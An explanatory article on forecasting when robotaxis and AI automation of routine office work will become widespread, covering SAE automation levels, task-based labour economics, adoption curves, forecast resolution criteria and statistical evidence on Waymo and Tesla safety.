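# Forecasting when driverless vehicles and AI automation of routine office work will be widespread

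## What would have to be automated: driving and routine office work

A driverless vehicle runs with no person in it responsible for driving or supervising. The most familiar kind is the robotaxi, which carries passengers for hire. Routine knowledge work is computer-based work that follows known procedures and has checkable results, such as bookkeeping, claims processing and standard customer support. Engineers have tried for decades to automate both. Knowing when machines will do a large share of either would help, for example, a city deciding whether to build a parking garage that should last forty years, or a student deciding whether to take a bookkeeping course.

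Economists writing in the early 2000s considered clerical work among the easiest tasks for computers and driving in traffic among the hardest. Driverless vehicles have since repeatedly missed their predicted dates, while AI has spread into office work faster than many forecasters expected.

### The levels of driving automation

Automated driving is usually described using the six levels in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from SAE International, an association of engineers. The levels divide the work differently between the person and the system. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, summarizes them in plain terms. A Level 0 car gives only warnings and momentary help. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both, but the person is still driving and must always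 watch the road. At Level 3 the system does all the driving while the person stays ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no human driver within a limited service area. A Level 5 system, which nobody sells, would work without such limits.

Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to keep their eyes on the road, according to TimesLIVE's *Ford to offer its first hands-off driver-assistance system in 2028* (2026). The same article also puts Tesla's "full self-driving", as sold on personal cars, at Level 2, so a product's name is a poor guide to its level. SAE International assigns the level to whichever feature is engaged at the time rather than to the car, which may have several features.

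The Arcfox Alpha S, an electric sedan from the Chinese carmaker BAIC, is a good example of Level 3. China's industry ministry approved it and one other model for public roads in December 2025. On designated stretches of road, the car steers, accelerates and brakes within a single lane (People's Daily, *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving*). The driver may look away briefly but may not leave the seat, unfasten the seat belt or close their eyes for long. Volkswagen has a Level 3 test permit in the Chinese city of Hefei and is aiming for deliveries in 2027 (Lambert 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). Ford and General Motors have announced Level 3 cars for 2028.

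Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's driverless car project, runs a Level 4 robotaxi service that carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. It offered this service well before Ford or General Motors had a Level 3 car to sell, which shows that the industry does not reach the levels in order. Progress at Level 3 is rather weak evidence for forecasting driverless traffic, because a Level 3 car still has a driver.

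A Level 4 service can be common in one city and absent from the next because it works only within its operating domain, the places, roads, speeds and weather it was designed for. ANSI (2018), the American standards institute, lists geography, traffic, speed and type of roadway among the possible limits. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the examples of a feature that covers only freeway traffic jams and one that covers only a single neighborhood in good weather. Outside its domain, a feature does not operate at all. According to the summary chart from SAE International (2021), features at Levels 3 and 4 "will not operate unless all required conditions are met".

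Extending a domain takes work in each new place. *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics* (Susskind, 2017) quotes the labor economist David Autor's 2014 description of Google's cars. The cars compared their sensor readings with maps on which people had marked by hand exactly where roads, signals and signs were, and Autor thought them closer to a train on invisible tracks than to an adaptable human driver. An operator that works this way has to make such a map of each new city before it can carry anyone there. Permission can also vary by place. The Chinese Level 3 pilots may run at up to 80 kilometers per hour on designated highways and urban expressways in Beijing, but in Chongqing they may run only in congestion and at up to 50.

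### Routine tasks, non-routine tasks and a claims clerk

The nearest equivalent to the SAE scale for office work is a framework from labor economics. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) treated every job as a bundle of tasks and asked which of them a computer could take over. They called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and non-routine if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them down. They drew on the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that people know more than they can tell and that a skilled driver cannot pass on the skill by explaining how a car works.

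A second distinction, between cognitive and manual tasks, gives four boxes. An imaginary claims clerk at a car insurer has something in each.

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| **Cognitive** | Checking that the policy was in force on the day of the accident; subtracting the deductible; recording the payment | Working out from a rambling letter what happened; noticing that the photographs do not fit the story; persuading an angry customer to accept an offer |
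| **Manual** | Sorting the incoming mail by type of claim | Driving out to photograph a damaged car |

Autor and colleagues expected computers to replace people in routine tasks, both cognitive and manual. They expected computers to make people more productive in non-routine cognitive tasks, and saw little scope for either effect in non-routine manual tasks, where they placed truck driving. American data supported much of this. Autor and colleagues ranked jobs by how much of each kind of task they contained, relative to the distribution of jobs in 1960. Between 1970 and 1998, the average job fell from about the 52nd percentile to the 44th for routine cognitive work, and rose from about the 51st to the 62nd for non-routine interactive work, such as managing and persuading. The shifts were concentrated in the industries that computerized fastest.

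"Routine" has two meanings here. An office manager would call most of the clerk's day routine, including the letters, because there is a procedure for handling them and a supervisor can check the outcome. In the strict 2003 sense, reading a rambling letter is not routine, because nobody can write out rules for understanding one. This helps explain why insurers still employed claims clerks after forty years of office computers. Ordinary software did the lookups and arithmetic, while clerks did the steps in between. Much of the routine knowledge work left for AI to automate is therefore work that computers could not do under the original framework.

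### The left turn

The best-known illustration of that supposed limit is the unprotected left turn, in which a driver with no green arrow must find a gap in the oncoming cars. In *The New Division of Labor*, Levy and Murnane (2004) set out to explain which work would stay with people. They arranged information-processing tasks along a spectrum, as Memex's *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles* recounts. Near one end was the decision to grant a mortgage. A credit score predicts fairly well who will repay, so a lender can reduce the decision to a rule, and by 2004 computers had almost entirely taken over mortgage underwriting. Driving was toward the other end. Levy and Murnane imagined a bakery truck fitted with a video camera and other sensors, and granted that these could capture what the driver sees. But they wrote that a left turn across traffic involves so many factors that "it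 is hard to imagine discovering the set of ..." behind the driver's behavior.

Six years later Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. Frey and Osborne (2013) compare the two events in *The Future of Employment* to warn against underestimating machines.

Levy and Murnane were probably right that no one could write down the rules for a left turn, but their conclusion that no computer could make one rested on an unstated assumption that a programmer has to supply the rules. In machine learning the programmer supplies examples instead, such as many hours of recorded traffic. The software starts with a large set of adjustable numbers, uses them to predict what the oncoming cars will do or what a good driver would do next, compares the prediction with the recording, and shifts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions it can predict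 well in situations that were not in the recordings, though no one has given it a rule for judging a gap in traffic. Language models learn to read a rambling letter in much the same way, from text.

Economists disagree about whether machine learning undermines the distinction between routine and non-routine work. Autor argues in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* that learning machines infer the rules people apply but cannot state. On that view, the boundary has moved but still marks what machines can do. Susskind thinks the boundary is no longer useful, because a machine need not follow human rules, whether stated or tacit. The chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining 200 million positions a second, which no grandmaster does. A more recent system matched dermatologists at recognizing skin cancer by searching for patterns across 129,450 past cases.

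Susskind has the stronger argument, at least for forecasting. The examples suggest that forecasters who study how people do a job and reason from there to what AI will manage are often wrong, mostly because they underestimate the machine. Such reasoning would work if machines could only recover the rules people follow. Still, the 2003 paper deserves some credit. Autor and colleagues wrote that the limit held "at present", and in a footnote they called it a fallacy to think that a computer must copy everything a person does, since cash machines had replaced much of a bank teller's work without making conversation. In another footnote they borrowed the economist Herbert Simon's remark that controlling the environment is a substitute for flexibility, which fairly describes the Level 4 operating domains of twenty years later.

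The four boxes are still a good way to list the tasks in a job, but they no longer show which of those tasks a machine can do. Only testing actual systems can determine that.

### Tasks and jobs

Automating a task does not always automate the job. It did in mortgage underwriting, which consisted so largely of one decision that automating the decision eliminated the job. More often the job changes. Levy and Murnane compared official descriptions of a secretary's work written 25 years apart. The older one covered typing, shorthand and callers, while the newer one added training staff and doing research on the internet. There were relatively fewer secretaries by then, but the occupation had survived even though much of its original work was gone.

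Drivers' jobs are also bundles of tasks. A truck driver inspects the vehicle, secures the load and deals with people at pickup and delivery. In *Truck-Driving Jobs*, Gittleman and Monaco (2020) rejected media accounts of an imminent mass loss of these jobs. A job can also survive while the skill it requires loses market value. In the Issues in Science and Technology interview *How Is AI Shaping the Future of Work?*, Autor says that knowing the streets used to be worth a lot to a taxi driver, but that phones now provide that knowledge.

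Partial automation, however, saves labor sooner in office work than in driving. If software takes over half of a claims clerk's tasks, the insurer can process the same claims with fewer clerks. A taxi that drives itself for 95 percent of a trip still needs a driver aboard, so the company saves no wages until the system can complete whole trips alone. Driving automation can therefore improve for years with almost no effect on employment and then have a large effect within a single city. The effect on office employment should be more gradual and harder to see.

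### Capability dates and adoption dates

A forecaster also has to specify whether a prediction is about the capability date, when a system can do the work to the required standard, or the adoption date, when such systems do some stated share of it. The Prius prototypes that Google announced in 2010 met neither condition, but many people took the announcement to mean that the adoption date was close.

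The gap between a technology becoming feasible and its widespread adoption can be very long. Frey and Osborne note that the first documented assembly line dates from 1804, but manufacturers adopted continuous-flow production on a larger scale only late in that century. Sometimes the obstacle is political. When William Lee invented a knitting machine in 1589, Queen Elizabeth I refused him a patent because she feared it would ruin the hand-knitters. Frey and Osborne's headline estimate, that about 47 percent of US employment was at risk from computers, is about technical capability. They wrote that they could not fully capture the factors behind decisions to automate, and the estimate includes no adoption date.

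Adoption often follows an S-shaped curve. At first a product's share grows slowly in absolute terms, because the product is expensive and few buyers trust it. Growth speeds up as prices fall and early users show that it works, then slows when only difficult uses and reluctant buyers remain. For example, if driverless cars provide 1 percent of a city's taxi rides and the ratio of driverless rides to all others doubles every year, from 1:99 to 2:99 to 4:99, their share will be about 14 percent after four years, 72 percent after eight and 98 percent after twelve.

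| Year | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless share of rides | 1% | 4% | 14% | 39% | 72% | 91% | 98% |

The share of rides in driverless cars rises by 3 percentage points in the first two years and by 33 between years 6 and 8. A forecaster in year 2 who extended the latest annual gain in a straight line would expect driverless cars to take another 24 years to reach half of all rides, but on the curve they take less than five. Assuming that the share doubles every year also fails, because it would put more than 100 percent of rides in driverless cars by year 7.

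Small errors in the early growth rate can also change the forecast by years. If the ratio grew by half each year instead of doubling, the share after one year would be 1.5 percent instead of 2, a difference that a few weeks of bad weather could hide, but the halfway point would come almost five years later. The curve could also level off far below 100 percent if, for example, driverless cars were banned in snow or the law required a licensed person to sign every claims decision. The first few years of data might not show this.

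## Choosing the event and the threshold to forecast

Experts surveyed for McKinsey's *Where to next?* expect robotaxis to spread worldwide "at a large scale" in 2030. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) projects that large robotaxi deployments will stay limited to selected cities. These forecasts may not conflict, since a thousand robotaxis in each of forty cities would fit both. To judge whether a forecast came true, readers need to know what to count, where, by when and from whose figures. Forecasters call the written rules that specify these details the resolution criteria.

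### The LEAP question on ride-hailing

One of the more careful questions about driverless vehicles comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of monthly surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts and compares them with superforecasters, people with a proven record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The question was what percentage of US ride-hailing trips would be provided by vehicles at SAE Level 4 or above in 2027 and in 2030. Because the measure is a share of trips, a one-mile ride counts as much as a twenty-mile ride. It covers only rides that passengers book electronically, which excludes taxis hailed from the curb.

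No official figure for this share exists, so the LEAP team estimated one. Waymo had reported more than 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025, or about 36,000 a day. The team used public data, mostly about Uber and Lyft, to estimate that all US ride-hailing came to 13.6 million rides a day in 2024. Dividing the two daily figures gives 0.265 percent, which panelists saw as "0.27% as of Q4 2024". That date is slightly wrong, since the Waymo figure is from April 2025. Axios' *Future of Mobility*, from April 2026, gives 500,000 paid trips a week, which is about 0.53 percent by the same method if total ride-hailing has not grown since 2024.

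The answer will come from credible reports, such as the financial reports of companies with at least 1 percent of US ride-hailing or at least 5 percent of US driverless ride-hailing. The data cutoffs are January 1, 2028 and January 1, 2031. If such reports are unavailable, the institute will decide with the help of at least three industry experts from outside the panel.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains how to test such a question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Mayland first considered whether SAE might redefine Level 4 before the deadline, and thought it unlikely. Mayland then considered whether the institute had calculated the baseline the same way it would calculate the result. The baseline used only figures from Waymo, which is fairly open about its rides. The result will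 also depend on Tesla, Uber, Lyft and perhaps companies that do not exist yet, and they may be less open.

That worry was justified, since Uber (2026) describes the size of its driverless business only as "millions of autonomous trips per year". Even Waymo, which was running commercial services in 13 metropolitan areas by September, withholds its exact fleet sizes, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). For now the vagueness does little harm, because Americans take about 5 billion ride-hailing trips a year and an error of 10 million changes the driverless share by only 0.2 percentage points. By 2030, an equally vague report could leave the share uncertain by several points.

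There are other ways to get the count wrong. A Waymo ride booked through Uber could appear in both companies' totals. Tesla has begun selling its driverless Cybercab to selected customers, and *To Own or Not to Own?* (2026) analyzes a market in which private owners rent such cars out. If owners used small apps to do this, the companies running the apps might fall below both reporting thresholds. The cutoff date is also ambiguous. Companies usually publish fourth-quarter results in the new year, so if the cutoff applies to publication, the busiest quarter would be left out. With driverless rides doubling every year, that would make the annual share about a tenth too low.

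Regulators' data would avoid some of these problems. California's utilities commission counted 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). A forecaster who wants a question that will certainly resolve could reasonably ask about California alone.

### Four thresholds for driving

Ride-hailing is only one use of driverless vehicles. The table lists four thresholds for driving and four for office work, roughly in the order they are likely to be crossed. Events in the same row will not necessarily happen at the same time.

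| | Driving | Routine office work |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Paid driverless service in one city | AI assists with some tasks |
| **2** | A fifth of ride-hailing trips | AI does whole tasks unaided |
| **3** | Half of new cars | AI does most of an occupation's hours |
| **4** | Half of all miles | Employment in the occupation halves |

San Francisco crossed the first driving threshold years ago. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* reports 3,576 trips in automated vehicles there in March 2022 and 400,731 in December 2024. But a service in a city may not cover the trips people want to take. In 2022, the forecasting site Metaculus asked in *On January 1, 2024, will an ordinary person be able to take* about a self-driving taxi from Oakland to San Francisco at rush hour, and the answer turned out to be no.

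The median LEAP expert expected driverless vehicles to provide a fifth of ride-hailing trips in 2030. In a few cities, the share is already close to that. The data firm YipitData estimated that Waymo had 15 percent of bookings by value in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16 percent in Phoenix, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*. Nationally, a fifth would mean about 2.7 million rides a day, some 38 times what Waymo provided in April 2026. Most of those rides would have to come from cities where the company must still obtain permits, build depots and win customers. A newspaper could truthfully report Waymo's share in the same year as 15 percent, by value of bookings in San Francisco, or as half a percent, by number of trips nationwide.

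Half of new cars would be driverless only if private buyers wanted the technology and carmakers sold it to them, and a successful taxi service doesn't guarantee either. Goldman Sachs' *Partially autonomous cars forecast to comprise 10 percent of new vehicle sales* puts Level 4 cars at around 2.5 percent of global sales by 2030. In 2023 S&P Global Mobility expected fewer than 6 percent of light vehicles sold in 2035 to have any Level 4 function, with parking features among the first. Some carmakers are retreating even from Level 3. The IEA's *Autonomous vehicles* reports that Mercedes-Benz dropped its Level 3 system in early 2026 for one that can be used more widely but that the driver must supervise.

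Half of all miles takes longer still to reach, because old cars stay on the road. Suppose every car lasts 16 years and the driverless share of new cars rises steadily from zero to 100 percent over 20 years. In year 10, half of new cars are driverless, but only 16 percent of the cars on the road are. The share on the road reaches half in year 18. Robotaxis could shorten the wait, since each can work all day, but they start from a small base. Ride-hailing typically accounts for a single-digit percentage of traffic, according to *A Markovian Traffic Equilibrium Model for Ride-Hailing* (2026). If it were 5 percent, robotaxis that provided a fifth of ride-hailing would make up about 1 percent of traffic. However, if people gave up their own cars for robotaxis, driverless vehicles could account for half of all miles before they made up half of new cars.

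Anyone forecasting miles must also decide whether to count those driven without a rider. Hubbard reports that 47.9 percent of Waymo's miles in California had no rider aboard in the third quarter of 2026. Those miles belong in a study of congestion but not in a study of how people travel.

### Four thresholds for office work

Office work has no equivalent of a trip or a mile, so choosing a unit is harder. LEAP measures assistance as the share of US work hours in which workers say they had help from generative AI. Panelists saw a baseline of 2 percent. A later version of the underlying paper gave a range of 1.6 to 6.6 percent, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1 percent. This revision roughly doubled the baseline without any change in actual AI use.

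To measure the automation of whole tasks, an insurer could count the claims its software settles without anyone opening the file. Such automation can come years after software starts helping clerks. Software that drafts nine in ten settlements correctly is a great help to a clerk, but few insurers would let it pay claims without a person checking them.

A threshold of "most hours of an occupation" can miss automation if it counts only the hours of the workers who remain. Suppose an insurer has 100 claims clerks, software takes over 60 percent of their work, and the insurer then keeps 40 of them. Those 40 spend all their time on work the software does not do, so a survey of their hours would find no automation. The forecaster has to fix the list of work at the start and measure how much of it the software now does.

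Employment may then fall by less than the human work per claim. If cheaper processing brought this insurer twice as many claims, it would need 80 clerks, a cut of only a fifth. Employment can also halve without AI if, for example, the insurer moves the work abroad. Employment is the best measure for someone planning unemployment benefits, but a rather poor measure of what AI can do.

The choice of occupations matters too. LEAP also asked about jobs in three groups, using data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, but the groups are poorly matched to routine office work. The white-collar group includes lawyers, architects and software developers, but no bookkeepers or claims clerks. Customer service representatives are in the service group, with nurses and waiters. The number of customer service representatives fell by 4.6 percent between May 2023 and May 2024, while the service group as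 a whole grew by 0.4 percent.

### How much one definition can require

People often use forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in place of forecasts of office automation. In spring 2026 LEAP asked its panelists when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI for this question as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

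The strictest part of this definition is the word "every". A system that could do all the bookkeeping, claims processing and customer support in the country would not meet it if it fell short in a single specialty of law. An insurer also doesn't need software that beats nine clerks in ten, and might accept slightly worse work than an average clerk's at a tenth of the price. The median expert's date of 2050 is therefore a poor guide to when routine office work will be automated, which could happen much earlier.

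In other respects the definition is too lenient to describe adoption. It allows AI to cost five times as much as a human worker, but hardly any employer would pay $150 to process a claim that a clerk handles for $30. LEAP's 2025 scenarios for AI progress limited the cost of computing to a professional's pay for the same time, a fifth of what is now allowed. A footnote to the 2026 article gives a different definition, under which AI must beat the *top* human performance on the "vast majority" of non-physical tasks.

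The outcome also depends on a vote, which can be reasonable when nothing better is available but makes the answers easy to misread. In 2025 LEAP asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI at the end of 2030, and the average answer was 23 percent. Murphy and colleagues report this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, although the question was about a share of votes.

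### Remote staff, mapped zones and a clerk who checks everything

A robotaxi with remote assistance is driverless under the SAE standard. SAE International's *J3016* (2021) gives the example of a car that stops for a large object in its lane. A person elsewhere sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The person gives advice, but the system still does all the driving. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible, contrasts this with a person who steers the car past an obstacle with a joystick. A vehicle that depends on a person to steer it this way is Level 3.

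Waymo told a US senator that it had never used remote driving on the road, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). But some of its staff can prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 miles per hour. That ability might disqualify the whole service under a stricter rule, such as the one in Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2022, will a commercial, open to the public, ride-hailing* (2020), a question about China that excluded services whose remote monitors were capable of taking control.

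The SAE rule is the better one for most forecasts because it depends on who drives. Forecasters should pair it with a figure for how much help the cars need, since that determines how much labor they save. Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty for about 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). None of the seven companies that answered the senator disclosed how often assistants step in. The Californian data later showed about 4 assistance stops for every 100 Waymo rides.

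A privately owned car that drives unsupervised only in mapped zones is harder to classify. The feature is Level 4 inside a zone, but the owner drives everywhere else. Such a car could count toward "half of new cars" even if its owner drove 95 percent of its miles, and so could a car that only parks itself. A forecast about new cars should therefore state the minimum the feature must do, such as complete a typical commute. A forecast about miles should count only those driven with the feature engaged. The level also doesn't measure how well the system performs, because SAE International bases it on the role the designers intended for the system.

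Whether a system needs supervision is a much better test of automation for driving than for office work, because a supervised car still needs its driver. Wendling says that a car that usually drives itself but needs constant attention in case it errs does not have an automated driving system. By that standard, an AI that processes claims is only assisting if a clerk must check every output, however good its work. But if a claim takes a clerk 20 minutes to process and 5 to check, a quarter of the clerks can handle the same number of claims. Employment of clerks could halve before the AI completed any task unsupervised.

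### A checklist for a published date

1. What is the unit, and what is it a share of? Trips, miles, cars and revenue give different dates, as do tasks, hours and jobs.
2. Which places, roads or occupations does it cover?
3. Is it a capability date or an adoption date?
4. What may people still do, in the vehicle, from a remote center or at a desk?
5. What is the value today, calculated in the same way as the final result?
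6. Who will publish the deciding figure, and who decides if nobody does?
7. How likely does the forecaster think the event is by that date? A date with a 50 percent chance is of little use to someone who needs to be 90 percent sure.

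## Testing whether driverless vehicles are safe enough to spread

Driverless vehicles will not provide a fifth of ride-hailing trips, let alone drive half of all miles, unless regulators, insurers and passengers accept that they are safe. The obvious test is to compare their crashes per mile with those of human drivers. This works well for common crashes but badly for fatal ones, because they are so rare. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. At that rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would take more than 7,000 years to drive the average distance per death.

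### How many miles a test needs

In 2016 two researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, worked out how far a fleet would have to drive. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, began with the most favorable case, in which the cars drive n miles and nobody dies. Suppose the cars are in fact exactly as deadly as human drivers, with F deaths per mile. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − F. The chance of driving n such miles in a row is (1 − F)ⁿ, which for a very small F is almost exactly e^(−Fn). Once that chance falls to 5 percent, luck is a poor explanation for the clean record, and a statistician can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below F. Setting e^(−Fn) equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

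n = −ln(0.05) / F ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive the required distance, about 275 million miles. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

In the formula, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so to show that an event happens less than once in a given distance, a fleet must drive about three times that distance without it happening. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so testing the injury rate takes only about a seventieth of the miles.

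| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without any, to show the rate is no higher | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to measure such a rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row allows for a one in five chance that the test misses a real improvement. Safer cars also need more miles of testing to measure their death rate. Estimating a rate to within 20 percent takes about 96 events, however rare they are, so a car ten times safer than a human driver would need 88 billion miles to produce enough deaths. Showing that a car is safer than a human driver takes fewer miles if the difference is large, but by Kalra and Paddock's figures, a 5 percent improvement in the death rate would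 take 215 billion miles to detect.

"Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND paper, concluded that no company could prove its cars safe by test-driving them before release, and suggested pilot services as an intermediate step. Waymo later did roughly this, carrying passengers while the safety evidence accumulated.

The calculation leaves out everything known about a car except its mileage. A safety researcher objects in a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that nobody would build such a car without good prior reasons to trust it, and that the value of crash-free miles depends heavily on those reasons. If a car kills at either a tenth of the human rate or twice the human rate, a hundred million miles without a death are about eight times as likely at the lower rate. After those miles, an engineer who had been 90 percent sure that the car had the lower rate should be 99 percent sure, and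 one who had been 50 percent sure should be 89 percent sure.

A forecaster doesn't need proof about death rates, because cities and states have already let robotaxis expand without it. Injuries and airbag deployments provide a usable measure of safety within a few million miles. Relying on them is risky, though, because fatal crashes may have different causes, especially at high speed.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

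Waymo publishes data on its crashes and on the miles its vehicles drive with nobody at the wheel. The latest edition covers 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta up to June 2026. The RAND calculation's slightly higher figure of 275 million miles applies only to a record with no deaths. Waymo considers its distance too short to test deaths separately and counts them together with serious injuries.

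The human benchmark comes from police reports and traffic counts for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights it toward the districts where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury figure to allow for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported. Both the Waymo and human figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault.

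| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

The intervals here are based on the number of Waymo crashes and assume the human rate is exact. The interval for serious injuries is wide because Waymo had only three such crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Waymo's previous edition, which covered driving through December 2025, also implies three, so another 100 million miles added no serious-injury crashes. The count may be slightly too low, since Waymo marks a case as "unknown" if it cannot get the police report in time.

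The cars do best at intersections, where they had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. They had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians against an expected 93, and 9 with cyclists against 65. The reduction is much smaller for rear-end collisions, with 88 against an expected 169, presumably because a car can do little about the driver behind it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that Waymo's most recent peer-reviewed comparison, which used the same methods on 56.7 million miles, also found the largest reduction at intersections.

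### Objections and replies

The benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and many people would rather know how Waymo compares with a sober professional. Waymo says it cannot calculate this because nobody records how many miles such drivers cover. Kalra and Paddock cite alcohol as a factor in 41 percent of fatal crashes, distraction in 10 percent and fatigue in 2.5 percent, which suggests, very roughly, that sober, alert drivers might have less than half the average rate of serious crashes. If so, Waymo's rate would still be almost 90 percent below theirs.

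Insurance claims help answer another part of the objection, that Waymo's cars are newer than most. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a study in which the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those of human drivers. Property-damage claims were 88 percent lower than for drivers in general, and bodily-injury claims were 92 percent lower. The reductions were 86 and 90 percent when the comparison was with people driving recent models with modern safety features. Liability claims also reflect who was held responsible, and they do not depend on anyone calling the police.

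The benchmark for human drivers covers streets similar to Waymo's, which weakens the further criticism that Waymo drives on easier roads. Quartz (2026) mentions that the cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance, but human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles by Waymo's estimate, so such roads are hardly easy. The benchmark is not adjusted for time of day, however, and none of the cities in Waymo's earlier edition gets appreciable snow. The results are therefore good evidence about safety on city streets in mild climates, but very little evidence about safety in other conditions.

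An independent study now makes it less important that companies wrote the earlier ones. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. For *Rise of the machines*, they read the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 one by one and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers in the same places and years. Their rate of running into the back of another vehicle was 91 percent lower.

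IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) shows more uneven results by city. The crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin. The Austin result means little because the sample is so small. Collision Repair Mag puts it at about 555,000 miles, over which human drivers would be expected to have about two crashes. The San Francisco result is harder to dismiss, and suggests that minor crashes there have fallen much less than injuries. The institute's overall figure for injury crashes, an 81 percent reduction, is almost the same as Waymo's.

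Empty robotaxis can also skew comparisons of injuries, because a crash can't hurt passengers who aren't there. Jang found that 52 percent of driverless vehicles in crashes were empty, and that this explained about 42 percent of the apparent difference in severity between their crashes and those of human drivers. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer for the overall result, but the share of empty miles has been rising, so forecasters should check the airbag figures before crediting a further fall in injuries to better driving.

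The combined evidence makes it very likely that Waymo's cars are safer than the average human driver on the streets where they have driven most, so the capability date for those streets has passed.

### Tesla's driverless record

Outsiders know far less about Tesla than about Waymo. Federal rules make companies report crashes but not miles, so the IIHS researchers could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, which volunteers its driverless mileage. In July 2026 Tesla's AI chief cited more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Human drivers in the IIHS study had about four police-reported crashes per million miles, so over 380,000 miles they would average about 1.5 and have roughly a one in five chance of having none. Their expected number of serious injuries over that distance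 is below 0.1, so even a perfect record would be almost no evidence about Tesla's serious-injury rate.

Loynds (2026) reports in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that Tesla's Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months of service. That total is misleading because it mixes driverless service with testing. Four of the crashes happened in driverless service at about 5 miles per hour or less, and the two with reported injuries happened in high-speed tests with a test driver, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. Without the mileage driven in driverless service, nobody outside Tesla can tell whether four crashes is many or few.

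Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two earlier crashes in Austin that happened while a remote operator, not the software, was driving. One operator drove up a curb into a metal fence, and the other hit a construction barricade at about 9 miles per hour. Miles driven remotely are not Level 4 driving, so a forecaster would also want to know how many of Tesla's miles were driven that way.

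Tesla has many more supervised miles, but they don't show how safe its cars would be without supervision. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and the person supervising catches 99 in 100. There will be one crash per million miles with the supervisor and a hundred without. Supervision can also make the software look less safe than it is, since IIHS notes that monotony tires the people supervising and that many trust the system too much. Using heavily redacted federal records, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report three more deaths in which the roles of the software and the supervisor are hard to separate.

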